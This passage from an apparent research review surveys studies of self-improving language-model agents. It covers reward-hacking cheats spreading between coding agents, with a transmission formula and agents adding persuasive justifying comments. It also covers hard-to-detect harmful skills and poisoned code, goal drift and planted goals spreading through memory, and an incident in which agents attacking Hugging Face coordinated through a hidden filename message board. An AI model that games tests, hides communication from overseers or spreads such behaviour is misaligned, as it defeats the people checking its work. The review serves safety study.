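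Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide part of an answer in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They taught small models to cheat by training them with reinforcement learning on exploitable tests, then showed those models' programs to other models. The cheats spread through shared memory as well as through code. On hard tasks, the cheats sometimes kept spreading down a chain of agents after the original cheating agent had left.

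Their mathematical model gives a condition for this. Let k be the number of programs by others that an agent sees, θ the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them contains a cheat, and u its success rate when none do. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

R = kθ / u.

Suppose each agent sees five programs and has a 4% chance of copying a single cheat. If honest agents solve 80% of the tasks, R is 0.25 and the cheat soon dies out among the honest solutions. If they solve only 10%, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles.

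People could use this formula to predict the spread if θ stayed the same. But as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed one kind of cheat along, they added more comments justifying it, and the comments became more persuasive. Estimates of R exceeded 1 when the code included such comments. The agents had changed the material that later agents learned from, which is a modest example of a self-generated distribution shift. A value of θ measured with the original cheat would have been too low.

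It is also hard to predict which models will be vulnerable. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Yet in tests by Hu and colleagues, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat in up to 84.9% of its programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. When GPT-5.5 failed and got another chance with the test results, it cheated in 14% to 25% of those cases, which a test of only its first attempts would have missed.

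### Reading and undoing what an agent has learned

One reply to these worries is that people can see what a language-model agent has learned. Chen and colleagues point out that people can inspect and edit the harness from outside. *Evo-Harness* (2026) also describes its saved skill files as inspectable. People can compare today's files with last week's, find the bad one and delete it. The skill-update template in *SafeEvolve* (2026) includes a space for a note on rolling back the change.

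Developers can restore a model from a saved copy of its weights, which they can't do with a biological brain but could do with a brain-like AGI running as software. However, restoring an old copy discards everything learned since. Correcting the current weights is harder. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model additional safety training, its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

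There is good evidence that deleting lessons works when they are stored in files. An agent with frozen weights and no saved lessons is the same agent as before, and in Zhao's experiment replacing the lessons with padding brought behaviour back close to its original level. Checking skills can also prevent some of the harm. Mao and colleagues built a defence that cuts unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills that later lead to harm. With two learning methods, it lowered harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also lowered task completion there from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version lowered harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%.

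A bad lesson has to be found before it can be deleted, and reading the lessons may not be enough to find it. Every lesson in Zhao's experiment was harmless, so a reviewer would have approved them all. The unsafe steps in Mao's experiment mostly looked legitimate, averaging about 4 out of 5 for how acceptable they would seem to a reviewer. Some skills are risky only in combination, such as one that collects files and another that sends them somewhere. A library of 80 skills, about the size PILOT's reached, has 3,160 possible pairs.

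Public collections of skills are too large for anyone to read. The revised *SkillsBench* counted about two million skills, which would take one person more than 80 working years to read at five minutes each. An agent uses only a few of them, so its owner could check those, but agents aren't yet good at checking skills themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that model's refusal rate to 69%.

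Sharing makes rollback harder too. Deleting a skill from one agent's library doesn't delete the copies that other agents have made, or reverse the refunds and file leaks that resulted from it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a related problem in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board made of filenames. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, but the conditions that had led the agents to create it remained, and they eventually set it up again.

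The reply is weakest where people no longer read the code. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and the more an AI writes, the more its developers must rely on tests and AI reviewers. Hu and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught most cheats but also rejected legitimate solutions, and most of the reviewers missed more cheats when they could see that a program had passed its tests. Readable files still have an advantage over weights because people can investigate them after something goes wrong, but reading them helps less with predicting what will go wrong.

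### Has any agent acquired a new goal?

Most of these changes went in a fairly predictable direction. Agents did more of whatever had earned a pass, a good rating or a lower cost, much as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gamed its score. They learned new methods and became somewhat less restrained, but none of the experiments shows an agent developing a lasting goal of its own.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Recent models kept to profit almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted, models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. The score measured only how far a model had moved between the two goals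 the researchers supplied, so it wasn't designed to detect a third goal.

Drift may also reflect preferences the model already has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies three influences on whether coding agents abandon their instructions: the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context. If so, accumulated experience may sometimes bring out a tendency the model acquired in training instead of creating a new one.

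Goals can spread from one agent to another. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, an agent instructed to promote whale welfare messaged a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 coding agents, who then started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files. The team came up with the project, but the researchers had planted the cause, using a search program to find the wording that spread best. Harmful causes spread less easily, and a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

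Anderson thinks groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with large ambitions has more reason to recruit others. He considers it more speculative that a group's goals would grow over time. The Hugging Face attack doesn't support that idea, because the agents used extreme methods but stuck to the narrow aim of getting the answers to their cybersecurity evaluation.

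The refund agent comes closest to acquiring a goal through experience. It began to prefer refunds because they had been rewarded, which is roughly how Byrnes thinks people come to want money or popularity. But it was still trying to get good ratings, and without the stored episodes it would have had no reason to prefer refunds.

Most of these studies gave agents a task and measured how well they kept to it, so they could easily have missed a goal that nobody anticipated. A better test would let an agent choose its own projects and keep its memory for months, then assign it work that conflicts with those projects. If it kept returning to them, it would have something closer to a goal of its own. Szeider left agents without a task, but for only ten cycles, and never gave them other work.
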